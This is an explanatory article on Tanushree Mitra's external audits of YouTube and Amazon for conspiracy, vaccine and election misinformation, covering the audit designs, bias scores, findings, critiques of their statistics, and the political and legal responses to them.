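# Tanushree Mitra on algorithm auditing as a tool for platform accountability

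## What an algorithm audit is, and Mitra's first audit of YouTube (2020)

Tanushree Mitra, a computer scientist by training, is an associate professor in the University of Washington's Information School, where she heads the Social Computing and Algorithmic Experiences lab. She is also a founding co-director, with Bill Howe and Chirag Shah, of RAISE, the Center for Responsibility in AI Systems & Experiences. She and her students test YouTube, Amazon and, more recently, language models from the outside to find out what these systems show people.

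Search and recommendation algorithms control which videos, posts or products a person sees first. Companies mostly keep the code secret, so auditors have little choice but to work from the outside. Mitra writes on her University of Washington page that this opacity makes it impossible to determine how and when algorithms amplify biased or harmful content.

Publishing the code would be of limited help. X, formerly Twitter, released much of its recommendation code in 2023 and updated it in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the timeline a user sees and traced it back through the repository of roughly 615,000 lines. They reached 13 dead ends, where the running system needs models, services, label lists or settings that X left out. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2025 review of 176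 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

Researchers usually infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, which can show a pattern without revealing its cause. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) recounts an early example. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard looked at the Google ads that came up for 2,184 racially associated names, and found that ads suggesting an arrest record were far more common for Black-sounding names. The cause was unclear. Google might have targeted those names, or users might have been more likely to search for them and then click on such ads.

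An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithm's outputs against a law, a policy or a social standard. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) lists laws and regulations, societal values, ethical aims and industry norms as possible standards. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, adds that an audit must be an empirical study of a system in public use and must have a well-defined measure of the outcome. Of the 62 audits he reviewed, 25 dealt with search algorithms and only eight with recommendation algorithms. When Mitra moved to Washington in 2020, she told Grass (2020), in *Tanu Mitra adds to 'powerhouse' studying misinformation*, that auditing algorithms for problematic content was still fairly new.

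### Bots or volunteers

Mitra's group has collected outputs in two ways. In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users, so the researchers control what each account does. In a crowd-sourced audit, the researchers collect what the platform shows to real people on their own accounts.

The case for bots is control. If two accounts differ only in their stated age, then any difference in what they see comes from age or from chance, and the researchers can run more accounts to tell which. Volunteers differ in everything at once. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, add that it is hard to keep volunteers active and that recording what they see raises privacy issues. Volunteers are also expensive to recruit, as Juneja (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, points out.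 (This is the dissertation of Prerna Juneja, Mitra's co-author on most of these audits; Mitra chaired the committee.)

Bots often do not behave like real users, as Juneja concedes. Few people watch twenty chemtrail videos in a row and nothing else. For this reason, the group used volunteers for its later election audit. Bots also raise an ethical problem because they feed false activity into a platform that real people use. A crowd-sourced audit can do the same if it makes volunteers' accounts run searches the volunteers would never have run.

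### The 2020 audit of YouTube

In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) used bots to study whether personalization increases the misinformation that YouTube shows. Personalization here means the difference between what a platform shows an account with a particular history or profile and what it shows a comparison account without that history or profile. The researchers tested age, gender, location and watch history as possible causes.

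They picked five conspiracy topics that were both popular and demonstrably false: 9/11, chemtrails, the flat earth, the faked moon landing, and vaccines. According to Juneja, they started from Wikipedia's lists of conspiracy theories, removed cases where the truth is unsettled, such as the disappearance of flight MH370, and kept the five that people searched for most on YouTube between 2016 and 2018. They took 49 queries, such as "is the earth flat" and "moon hoax", from YouTube's search suggestions and Google Trends.

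They ran two kinds of experiments in 2019, search audits and watch audits. In the search audits, bots ran the queries from brand-new accounts and saved the top 20 results. Eight accounts covered four age groups and two genders. Other bots searched from states where a topic was especially popular or unpopular. The watch audits used 150 accounts. On each account, a bot watched 20 popular videos that took the same side on one topic, then searched. After every video, the bot saved the "Up-Next" video, which YouTube plays automatically, and the "Top 5" recommendations beside it.

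Much of the audit's design was meant to reduce noise. All the bots used the same version of Firefox on identical machines and searched at the same moment. They waited 20 minutes between queries because earlier work on Google had shown that a search can affect the results of later ones for up to about 11 minutes.

The bots collected 56,475 videos, of which 2,943 were unique. The researchers labelled each unique video +1 if it supported a conspiracy theory ("promoting" in the papers), 0 if it was neutral or irrelevant, and −1 if it opposed one ("debunking"). They counted 462 supporting, 501 opposing and 1,980 neutral videos, and most of the neutral ones had nothing to do with misinformation. On a trial batch of 158 videos, two labellers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

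### Scoring a list

A page of search results needs a single number, and a plain average would ignore that people look at the top first. The misinformation bias score, which the 2020 study calls SERP-MS, therefore weights each label by rank. For a list of n results, where x_r is the label of the result at rank r:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

The first result gets weight n, the second n − 1, and the last gets 1. The divisor is the sum of those weights, so the score runs from −1 (every result opposes misinformation) to +1 (every result supports it).

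A list of five videos might have the labels +1, 0, 0, −1 and −1, in that order. The weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 15. The weighted labels add up to 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the score is 2/15, or 0.13. In reverse order, they add up to −5 − 4 + 1 = −8, and the score is −8/15, or −0.53. The plain average is −0.2 both times, but the first list gets a positive score because the supporting video comes first and the two opposing ones come last.

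The researchers applied this score to the top ten search results. For recommendations they used the plain average.

### What age, gender, location and watch history did

For brand-new accounts, age, gender and location made no significant difference to the search results.

Once accounts had a watch history, their recommendations differed by age, location and gender, but only for certain combinations of topic and history. Age mattered in two comparisons. The researchers had expected the oldest group to get more misinformation, but it didn't in either. Location mattered in one comparison, where accounts in Ohio that had watched moon-hoax videos got more recommendations for videos supporting the hoax claim than accounts in Georgia. Gender mattered in eight, and the "male" accounts got more misinformation in seven of those. In four of the seven, the accounts had watched only neutral videos, which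 Juneja finds especially worrying.

These differences probably deserve less weight than that. A typical age or gender test compares 800 recommendations, but those came from just eight accounts in a single run, so the sample is much smaller than 800 independent observations. Tomlein and colleagues later found that identical bots shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. With so few accounts, some of the gender gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

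The study's bigger finding concerns watch history. The study was prompted by concern about filter bubbles, in which engaging with misinformation leads the platform to show more of it. With all topics pooled, accounts that had watched videos supporting misinformation did get more of it in both kinds of recommendation than accounts that had watched neutral videos. The pattern was less consistent within individual topics. The table lists the significant differences reported in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), where "supporting > neutral" means that accounts with a supporting history got more misinformation than accounts with a neutral one.

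| Topic | Top 5 | Up-Next |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | supporting > neutral and opposing | supporting > neutral and opposing |
| Chemtrails | supporting > neutral > opposing | supporting > opposing |
| Flat earth | neutral and opposing > supporting | supporting > opposing > neutral |
| Moon landing | supporting and opposing > neutral | opposing > neutral |
| Vaccines | neutral and opposing > supporting | opposing > neutral > supporting |

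The 2020 paper's results show a clear filter bubble for 9/11 and a fairly clear one for chemtrails. For the flat earth, the Top 5 list shows the opposite pattern, and for the moon landing, the Up-Next result doesn't fit a filter bubble at all. The abstract therefore overstates the findings when it describes a filter bubble for all topics except vaccines.

Vaccines differed from the other topics. Accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos got less misinformation in their recommendations than other accounts did. Across all the vaccine accounts, only 1.2% of Top 5 videos and 0.5% of Up-Next videos supported vaccine hesitancy. In search, however, the accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos saw more results supporting vaccine hesitancy. That effect is weak (p = 0.04, for one topic out of five) and disappears under the rank-weighted score.

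The vaccine result may reflect YouTube's promise in early 2019, after heavy press criticism, to act on vaccine misinformation. Hussein and colleagues concluded that YouTube was fixing the topics that journalists complained about and leaving the rest. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit 9/11 well. YouTube had also named 9/11 in a public pledge, yet 9/11 had the most misinformation of any topic in the recommendations.

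### The re-audit of 2021

YouTube changed its misinformation policies in 2020. In March 2021 Tomlein and colleagues, at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, repeated much of the test to see whether things had improved. They kept the five topics, the labelling scheme and both scores, and reused some of the queries and all the available videos. They ran ten bots per topic, whereas the first study made a single run. Each bot watched 40 supporting videos and then 40 opposing ones, so the researchers could also test whether a user can get out of a filter bubble.

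Overall, nothing had improved. The average search score went from −0.46 to −0.42 and the average for recommendations from −0.07 to −0.04, and neither change was significant. Single topics did move:

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
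| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32 (better) |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63 (worse) | −0.28 | 0.00 (worse) |

Only the three changes marked in words are statistically significant. Tomlein and colleagues also describe 9/11 as worse and chemtrails as better, and the averages did move in those directions, but neither change was significant. Small changes also deserve caution because some of the drift could come from the labelling. When the team relabelled the first study's videos, its labels matched the originals with a kappa of 0.69.

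The vaccine result is much too large for that. Among Up-Next videos, the share opposing misinformation fell from 77% to 19%, and the share supporting it rose from 1% to 11%. Whether YouTube's algorithm was to blame is harder to say. The pandemic had filled the site with new vaccine videos in the meantime, and Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new content explains most of the changes they saw. (Chemtrail searches had started to return a Lana Del Rey song.)

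The bots encountered no filter bubbles in search. After 40 supporting videos, the average search score was slightly better than at the start. Recommendations got worse, significantly for two topics. The share of supporting videos rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. The 9/11 bubble is the best-supported finding of the 2020 study because a different team found it again two years later with more runs.

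Recommendations improved when the accounts then watched opposing videos. The average score fell from 0.01 to −0.27, with significant improvement in every topic but the moon landing. Recommendations for 9/11 only returned to their starting level, while those for chemtrails, the flat earth and vaccines ended up better than before the accounts had watched anything. Search results changed less. Only those for vaccines improved significantly between the end of the supporting videos and the end of the opposing ones, although by the end every topic except 9/11 scored significantly better than at the start. These results show how the algorithm responds more than they offer a remedy, because a real person deep in a conspiracy theory is unlikely to sit through 40 videos debunking it.

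Afterwards, the same team checked every week whether the videos it had labelled were still on YouTube. The institute, KInIT, reported that videos supporting misinformation disappeared faster and in larger numbers than the others. YouTube may well have been removing misinformation while its recommendations stayed about as bad as before.

In 2019, vaccines were the only topic where watching misinformation on YouTube led to less of it in both kinds of recommendation. By 2021, they were the topic where YouTube had most clearly gotten worse, so the first audit's vaccine result was out of date within two years. Hussein and colleagues had run their queries only once and planned repeated runs for later. In its election audit of YouTube, *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), Mitra's group compared the two earlier audits and concluded that researchers have to audit platforms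 continuously, because a company can announce a policy without putting it into effect.

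## The Amazon vaccine audit and the pressure it put on the company (2021)

Mitra next turned from auditing videos to auditing shopping. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) measured how much vaccine misinformation Amazon showed people who searched for vaccines. They argue that Amazon's rankings and recommendations follow what earlier customers viewed and bought, so a book that sells well will rise even if its claims are false.

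They ran two experiments in 2020. In May, bots searched Amazon without logging in, to find out what it shows everyone. In August, they used 40 accounts to find out what changes once a shopper has a history.

### Searching without an account

The 48 queries came from Google Trends and Amazon's autocomplete suggestions, and ranged from "flu shot" to "anti vaccine shirt". Every day for 15 days, bots ran each query in a new incognito window under five sort orders: "featured" (the default), price from low to high, price from high to low, average customer review, and newest arrivals. They saved the top ten results each time, for a total of 36,000. They also opened the pages of the top three products and saved the first item from each of five kinds of recommendation, such as "Frequently bought together".

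Juneja and Mitra reused the stance labels from the YouTube audit (+1 for supporting misinformation, −1 for opposing it) but defined misinformation more broadly. Products labelled as supporting misinformation included anti-vaccine books, T-shirts with slogans such as "Jesus wasn't vaccinated", books that recommend homeopathy in place of medicine, and dietary supplements that claim to cure a disease without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Products that were unrelated to health, or that the labellers couldn't judge, counted as neutral. Six researchers helped to refine the labelling scheme, but Juneja alone labelled 3,367 products, about two thirds of the total. Paid online workers labelled the other 1,630, with three workers to a product.

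| | Items collected | Different products | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 36,000 | 3,180 | 333 (10.47%) | 286 (8.99%) |
| Product-page recommendations | 16,815 | 1,853 | 240 (12.95%) | 37 (2.0%) |

(For the last figure, the paper has 1.95% in one place and 1.99% in another.)

These percentages count each product once, however often it appeared. About one in ten distinct products supported misinformation. The abstract describes this as one in ten of the results on a shopper's screen, which is a different measure.

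For recommendations, Juneja and Mitra also give the average label over all 16,815 items, which is 0.417, compared with 0.109 when each product counts once. An average of 0.417 is only possible if at least 41.7% of the recommendations displayed supported misinformation, so Amazon must have been recommending the same few anti-vaccine products repeatedly. The figure depends on which pages the bots opened, and some of the queries were explicitly for anti-vaccine products.

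In all five kinds of recommendation, pages for supporting products carried more misinformation than other pages did. In four of the five, pages for *opposing* products also carried more than pages for neutral ones. Someone who opens the page for a book defending vaccines may therefore see an anti-vaccine book recommended, probably because the same customers look at both. The bots also found 98 supporting products in the sponsored slots, which sellers pay for.

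### Input, rank and output bias

A page of results can lean towards misinformation because Amazon selected many such products, or because it put the few it selected at the top. To separate the two, Juneja and Mitra borrowed three measures from earlier work on political bias in Twitter search. For a list of n results, where s_i is the label of the result at rank i:

$$\text{input bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad B(r) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i \qquad \text{output bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} B(r)$$

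$$\text{rank bias} = \text{output bias} - \text{input bias}$$

Input bias is the average label of all the results, regardless of order. B(r) is the average label of the top r results, and output bias is the average of B(r) over all ranks. Output bias gives more weight to higher-ranked results because the first result enters every one of those averages and the last enters only one. The misinformation bias score in the YouTube audit also favors higher ranks, but puts less weight on the top. Rank bias is output bias minus input bias, the amount added by the ordering.

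If three products are labelled +1, 0 and −1, in that order, the input bias is 0. The running averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the output bias is 0.5, and all of it comes from the ranking.

The query "vaccine" had an output bias of 0.99, which is exactly the score of a list whose first nine results support misinformation and whose tenth is neutral. Reordering such a list would achieve almost nothing, because the problem is which results Amazon selected. This was a worst case, taken from a ranking of the 20 most biased combinations of query and sort order. But the problem wasn't limited to May 2020. Government Technology's *Academic Study Some Algorithms Promote Vaccine Misinfo*, a reprint of a Seattle Times article from January 2021, describes a search for "vaccine" in Amazon's bookstore in which the top eight results were all anti-vaccine books.

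Results for the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine, sorted by price from low to high, had the opposite problem. Their input bias was −0.1, so opposing products outnumbered supporting ones, but the rank bias was +0.065 because the supporting ones ranked higher.

Juneja and Mitra conclude from cases like this that Amazon's ranking algorithm favours misinformation, but that is doubtful when products are sorted by price, because a positive rank bias may only mean that anti-vaccine products are cheap. Sorting by customer review gave the highest output bias, and customers' ratings are a likely cause. Among the heavily reviewed books picked for the second experiment, those supporting misinformation had 4.7 to 4.9 stars and those opposing it had 4.2 to 4.7. The best evidence about Amazon's own ranking is the default "featured" order, where six of the ten topics had a positive rank bias. Only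 "newest arrivals" leaned towards products opposing misinformation overall.

### Forty accounts and their twins

In the second experiment, accounts built a history for seven days, from 12 to 18 August 2020. Each account repeated one of six actions every day:

- searching for a book
- searching for it and clicking on it
- clicking on it and adding it to the cart
- clicking on it and marking its top positive review as helpful
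- following an author or other contributor
- searching for the book on Google

Each account dealt with only one kind of book, either supporting, neutral or opposing. Two accounts covered each combination, for a total of 36 accounts. The researchers chose not to buy and return books or write fake reviews, because that could have harmed sellers and misled customers.

The other four accounts were there to measure how much results varied by chance. Two controls ran the same 48 searches as the other accounts but built no history, and each control had a twin that performed the same actions. Any difference between a control's results and its twin's must come from chance, or at least from something other than history. An account with a history therefore shows personalization only if its results differ from the control's by more than the twin's do.

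Juneja and Mitra compared the lists using the Jaccard index and Kendall's tau. The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two top-ten lists with nine items in common score 0.82. Kendall's tau compares the order of the items and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For three of the sort orders, twins scored above 0.8 on both measures. Accounts with a history differed from the controls no more than the twins did, so Amazon wasn't personalizing those lists.

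Under the "featured" sort, twin accounts scored below 0.8 on the first measure and below 0.2 on the second. Their results seldom matched, so the researchers couldn't tell personalization from noise. This leaves the most important case unresolved, because "featured" is the default, and sorting by price or date gives Amazon little room to personalize. Many more copies of each account might have averaged out the noise.

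The study found that shoppers with a history of interest in false health products got more misinformation in their recommendations, but not in their search results. The Spokesman-Review's *UW study finds Amazon promotes vaccine lies, especially to already misinformed users* wrongly reported that these shoppers would get more of it in their search results.

### What clicking did to the homepage

Amazon personalized the homepage only for accounts that had clicked on a product. Among these, accounts that had interacted with books supporting vaccine misinformation got the most misinformation, and those that had interacted with books opposing it got the least. For accounts that clicked on supporting books, or clicked and marked a review as helpful, the share of recommendations supporting misinformation rose daily and reached 100% of the homepage recommendations the researchers analysed on the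 fourth day. Accounts that had put the same books in their carts got less misinformation.

The abstract highlights this last result, and Juneja and Mitra read it as Amazon pushing harder when a customer is interested but hasn't decided to buy. The evidence for that is weak. The study used two accounts for each action, and its significance tests compared books of different stances but didn't compare clicking with adding to the cart. The researchers also labelled only the first two products in each row of the homepage. Adding a product to the cart brings up an extra row, "Inspired by your shopping trends", and a few harmless products there could account for the lower average.

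The evidence for the filter bubble itself is stronger, because it appeared for all three actions that involved a click, and on product pages as well as homepages. But like the YouTube bots' activity, these accounts' activity was far more narrowly focused than that of real customers.

### Did pressure move Amazon?

The paper ends with steps Amazon could take, such as showing a meter of misinformation above search results, warning customers about authors known for anti-vaccine books, and no longer selling sponsored slots for such books. It also mentions a ban as an "extreme" option. Juneja and Mitra doubted that the company would do any of this without sustained pressure. No regulator was monitoring the quality of what platforms sold, so they theorized that an audit could pressure a company to act by making a problem public. They cite as support Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 study of what happened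 after researchers publicly named companies whose AI products were biased.

When the Seattle Times covered the study in January 2021, Amazon replied that it gives customers "access to a variety of viewpoints" and doesn't design its tools to favour any of them. It had recently added a banner above search results for "vaccine" that linked to the federal government's page of facts about COVID-19 vaccines.

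In September, Representative Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sent a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that cited the study twice (Office of Rep. Schiff, 2021). The first citation was for the finding that "over 10%" of results contained misinformation, and the second was for the claim that Amazon's algorithms boosted anti-vaccine products. Schiff asked how Amazon kept its recommendations from promoting false health information, and wrote that he wanted the answers to identify potential needs for federal regulation.

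Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff found vaccine misinformation on Amazon without the audit. According to her office's *Warren Investigation Finds Amazon Provides Consumers With COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), they searched the site for a few terms such as "COVID-19" and "vaccine" in late August and found books full of falsehoods near the top of the results. Warren gave Amazon 14 days to publish a report on its algorithms and a plan to change them. A handful of searches seems to have embarrassed the company about as much as the audit's 36,000 results. But the audit could measure things a staff member can't easily see, such as how recommendations change over a week of clicking.

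Amazon did not give Warren the report or the plan. Brian Huseman, its vice president of public policy, replied that search and recommendations are meant to help customers find products they want to buy, GeekWire reported in December 2021. Amazon told GeekWire that it would keep listing the books because customers want "a wide variety of viewpoints". *The Truth About COVID-19*, which Warren had singled out, was still among the top four results for "COVID-19". Mitra said that the study's keywords still brought up similar anti-vaccine books and unapproved medicinal products, and that what Amazon had done since the study was "not very clear, not very transparent".

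(GeekWire also wrote that the study had flagged about 5,000 products linked to misinformation. The entire dataset had 4,997 products, including neutral ones and ones unrelated to health. The supporting products in the search results numbered 333.)

### What Amazon had done in March 2021

Amazon had already changed how it handled anti-vaccine books six months before the two letters. This became public when the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) published internal emails obtained by subpoena. On 2 March 2021, Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser to President Biden, wrote to Amazon about "high levels of propaganda and misinformation and disinformation" in its store. He and a colleague had searched the store themselves. Amazon decided against intervening manually that day because it would be "too visible". By 9 March, the day of a scheduled meeting with the White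 House, it had created a "Do Not Promote" class for anti-vaccine books and assigned 43 products to it.

The committee's Republican majority staff conclude that White House pressure caused the change, and several emails support them. One employee named "criticism from the Biden Administration" as the impetus, and another wrote that the change was "due to criticism from the Biden people". But Amazon's vice president of public policy testified that the policy had already been under consideration for about a month and that his team had asked the books team to speed up. The White House certainly affected the timing, but it is less clear whether Amazon would have adopted the policy without that pressure.

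The published account gives no reason to credit the study, even though it had appeared shortly before February. The chapter on Amazon doesn't mention Juneja and Mitra, and the emails it describes are about the White House. The second half of their theory gets some support, because a company under pressure changed how it treats anti-vaccine books. But the change was small, and similar books still ranked high in December. Outsiders also had no way to learn of the change at the time. An audit can detect that results have shifted, but Amazon's decision and its reasons came out only through subpoenas.

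### The free-speech objection

The committee's main objection is that the First Amendment bars the government from suppressing lawful speech through private companies. It argues that the White House restricted books and public debate by coercing Amazon. To act faster, Amazon temporarily put vaccine books into a class meant for extremist content.

American courts allow officials to use persuasion but not coercion. The people behind *The Truth About COVID-19*, with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as lead plaintiff, sued Warren over her letter and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judges Watford and Bennett (2023), in *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren*, both ruled against them but disagreed about how close the case was. Watford, writing for the Ninth Circuit panel, held that a single senator has no power to punish Amazon by herself, that Warren had made no threat, and that rousing public pressure is a core part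 of public discourse. He also found no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms in response. Bennett thought a reasonable reader could find parts of the letter coercive, since Warren had called Amazon's conduct "potentially unlawful" and could have pushed for hearings or a criminal referral.

Watford's reasoning protects researchers who publish an audit and politicians who quote it to shame a company. The White House emails are a harder case because, as Watford noted, a letter like Warren's could seem more threatening if it came from an executive official who could use power unfairly against the company. The emails to Amazon that the committee describes contain criticism and requests for a meeting, but no stated penalty. The committee argues that the threat was implicit because the companies needed the administration's goodwill on other matters, but its examples of that leverage come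 from Facebook and YouTube.

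## Testing whether YouTube enforced its election-misinformation policy (2022-2023)

Mitra's next audit, *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, tested whether YouTube followed one of its own rules. About two years after the 2020 US presidential election, Prerna Juneja, Md Momen Bhuiyan of Virginia Tech and Mitra examined how YouTube was handling false claims of fraud in that election.

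In *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020), YouTube said it would remove videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. The rule covered only videos uploaded on or after 9 December 2020, the day after the "safe harbor" deadline for states to settle disputes over their results. Until then YouTube had let some of these claims stand because officials were still finalizing the count. News coverage and commentary could stay up if they gave enough context.

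Ahead of the 2022 midterms, YouTube (2022) confirmed that it was still removing such videos. It also said that search and the "watch next" panel would favour established news sources, and that it would avoid widely recommending "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

The researchers call their study a post hoc audit, meaning an audit of how a platform treats a past event that still matters, done after the platform has set a policy on it. The 2020 election still mattered in 2022 because candidates were campaigning on the claim that it had been stolen. Waiting also helped the audit because the facts were settled and YouTube had had plenty of time to act. The drawback is that YouTube may already have removed the worst videos, in which case the auditors could not examine them.

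### Ninety-nine people and a browser extension

The group recruited volunteers through Twitter and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 575 people who completed the first survey, 400 qualified, 99 took part, and 94 stayed for the full nine days. The 99 participants were 39 Democrats, 34 independents and 26 Republicans. 22% agreed that the election had been stolen from Donald Trump, and 74% disagreed.

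Each participant installed TubeCapture, a Chrome extension that opened YouTube in two windows at once, one signed in to the participant's account and one incognito. The incognito window served as the comparison because YouTube doesn't personalize it.

Every day the extension saved the participant's homepage and then played five seed videos, the starting points for collecting recommendations, for two minutes each. After each seed, it followed YouTube's next recommended video five times, saving every page. These five videos make up an up-next trail. The extension then saved the homepage again and ran 88 searches, always in the same order.

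The audit used 45 seed videos, 15 for each stance. The seeds for days one to three supported election misinformation, those for days four to six were neutral, and those for days seven to nine opposed it. At the end of each phase, the extension deleted the history it had created.

The seeds came from a public dataset by Anton Abilov and colleagues of about 12,000 YouTube videos that Twitter users had shared while arguing about voter fraud. The researchers labelled 890 of the most viewed and took the top 15 for each stance. (For the neutral group there was little to choose from, because only 16 videos qualified.)

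The researchers took their search queries from Google Trends and from uploaders' tags on videos shared by accounts promoting fraud claims. The queries ranged from "presidential election 2020" to "dominion voter fraud". They included some unpopular searches because conspiracy videos can fill the results when few credible videos match a term.

### The ethics of borrowing an account

This design plays conspiracy videos through a real person's account, so YouTube might recommend more of them to that person. To prevent this, the extension ran in background windows and deleted the history afterwards. The researchers told participants about the deletion, stored no email addresses and set the extension to expire when the study ended. Their university's review board approved the plan.

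The main safeguard depends on YouTube's assurance that deleted items stop influencing recommendations. Juneja tested this with a few queries and videos and found that deletion worked almost immediately, but the group didn't test all the seeds.

To protect participants' privacy, the researchers chose not to examine their viewing histories. They therefore had to take people's word that they used YouTube for election news, and they couldn't tell what in a person's history had led to a particular recommendation.

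### Labelling 47,000 videos

Two people labelled 196 videos separately and, even after several discussions, disagreed on 33.6% of them. Seven researchers then worked through further batches, with advice from a specialist in election misinformation, until they agreed on labelling rules.

Some of the rules require judgement. Footage of dumped mail counted as misinformation if the video used it to undermine confidence in postal voting, but not by itself. A live stream of a hearing where witnesses alleged fraud counted as supporting misinformation if the title, description and opening gave no context. According to the paper, all the labellers and the outside specialist leaned left or centre-left. Conservative labellers might well have called some of those live streams neutral.

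The extension collected about 47,000 different videos, too many to label by hand. The group labelled 1,741 of them, using paid online workers for 545, and used these to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels automatically. The classifier used each video's title, description and tags, and the political leaning of its channel.

| Label | Labelled by hand | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 124 | 431 |
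| Opposing | 257 | 1,868 |
| Neutral | 228 | 1,658 |
| Irrelevant | 1,132 | 43,041 |

The classifier was 91% accurate in tests, but that figure is a poor measure of how well it found videos supporting misinformation, which make up less than 1% of the dataset. A program that marked every video as irrelevant would match 92% of the labels in the last column without finding any misinformation. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant videos as supporting, there would be about 430 false positives, as many as there are videos in the whole supporting class.

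The most relevant measures here are precision (the share of videos marked as supporting that really are) and recall (the share of truly supporting videos that the classifier finds). The researchers report neither for this class, only an overall F1 score of 0.90, which combines the two. Another concern is that the classifier uses the channel's leaning, so it could mark a video as supporting partly because Fox News posted it.

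### Search leaned against misinformation

The average misinformation bias score was negative for 84 of the 88 queries, meaning their results leaned against misinformation. The exceptions were "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage", "ballots thrown out" and "stop the seal" (presumably a misspelling of "stop the steal"). Across all the signed-in searches, the extension found 959 different videos opposing misinformation and 103 supporting it. A gap that wide would probably remain even if a fair number of videos were mislabelled.

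YouTube barely personalized these results. They were nearly the same in both windows, and the scores were nearly the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents on all nine days. But 34% of participants had believed that YouTube personalizes search to a great extent.

Results for searches about fraud leaned further against misinformation than results for general searches about the election. The researchers infer that YouTube had paid more attention to the fraud queries. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a search for "voter fraud evidence" is likely to bring up videos that take a side, while one for "presidential election results 2020" is likely to bring up vote counts, which score 0.

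### Recommendations depended on the seed

The up-next trails differed greatly between the signed-in and incognito windows, so the researchers describe them as highly personalized. But the signed-in trails contained no more misinformation than the incognito ones (p = 0.53), which suggests that the seed video matters more than the user's history.

I would be more cautious about both halves of that result.

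Part of the difference between the windows must be due to chance. The Amazon audit used twin accounts to measure chance differences, but the election audit had none. These differences also build up along a trail, because one different video changes everything after it.

The p-value comes from pooling all the participants. If a history of watching fraud videos leads to more misinformation and a history of watching CNN leads to less, the two effects could cancel out. James Bisbee and colleagues had real users click through YouTube's recommendations in the fall of 2020. YouTube showed users who already doubted the election three times as many election-denial videos as it showed the others, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

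The researchers report a filter bubble, in which trails from supporting seeds had the highest misinformation scores and trails from opposing seeds had the lowest. This held for all three political groups. Their published table of every step in the trails, sorted by the labels of the two videos involved, shows a rather different pattern.

In the Democrats' supporting trails, steps from one supporting video to another made up 0.38% of all steps. That understates the risk, because most steps don't start from a supporting video. Steps from a supporting video to a neutral one made up another 18.57%, and steps to an opposing one 2.52%. The share of steps from a supporting video that led to another is therefore 0.38 / (0.38 + 18.57 + 2.52), or 1.8%. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but its figures give the following results:

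| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting trails: steps from a supporting video that led to another | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| Opposing trails: steps from an opposing video that led to another | 48.6% | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Share of all recommendations that supported misinformation, after supporting seeds | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| The same share, after neutral seeds | 3.3% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

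Someone who watched a video supporting the fraud claims was therefore unlikely to get another one next. The rate was highest for independents, which worried the researchers because independents may have been undecided about the claims. But the independents' rate is based on roughly 45 steps among 34 people, so a few participants could account for much of it.

The last two rows fit a filter bubble less well. In all three groups, supporting seeds led to less misinformation than neutral seeds did. After supporting seeds, opposing recommendations outnumbered supporting ones by 8.5% to 1.8% for Democrats and 6.2% to 4.2% for independents. Yet the reported scores for these trails are positive. The most likely explanation is that the scores included the seed video, which the researchers picked because it supports misinformation. If so, much of the reported filter bubble comes from that choice.

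Opposing videos clearly led to more opposing videos, but this may have had little to do with their stance. Many of the opposing seeds came from late-night comedy shows, and YouTube tended to follow a show with more of the same show. Trails that started from *Saturday Night Live* or *Last Week Tonight* contained, on average, fewer than one other channel.

Homepages changed little after any kind of trail. The direction of the changes is unclear because the printed formula and the explanation beneath it have opposite signs.

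### Was this enforcement?

The researchers conclude that YouTube had largely succeeded in removing election misinformation from search but still needed to improve its recommendations. The audit is good evidence of what YouTube's search returned in 2022, but much weaker evidence that the policy caused those results.

The group had no measurement from before the policy, which matters because YouTube's own figures suggest that mainstream news already dominated election search results before the company removed anything under the new rule. On the day it announced the rule, YouTube reported that 88% of the top ten results for election searches came from authoritative news sources, as did over 70% of election-related recommendations. For the 2022 midterms, it put the share of recommendations at 85%, according to Tubefilter (2022). YouTube decides which sources are authoritative, however, and the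 two elections aren't directly comparable.

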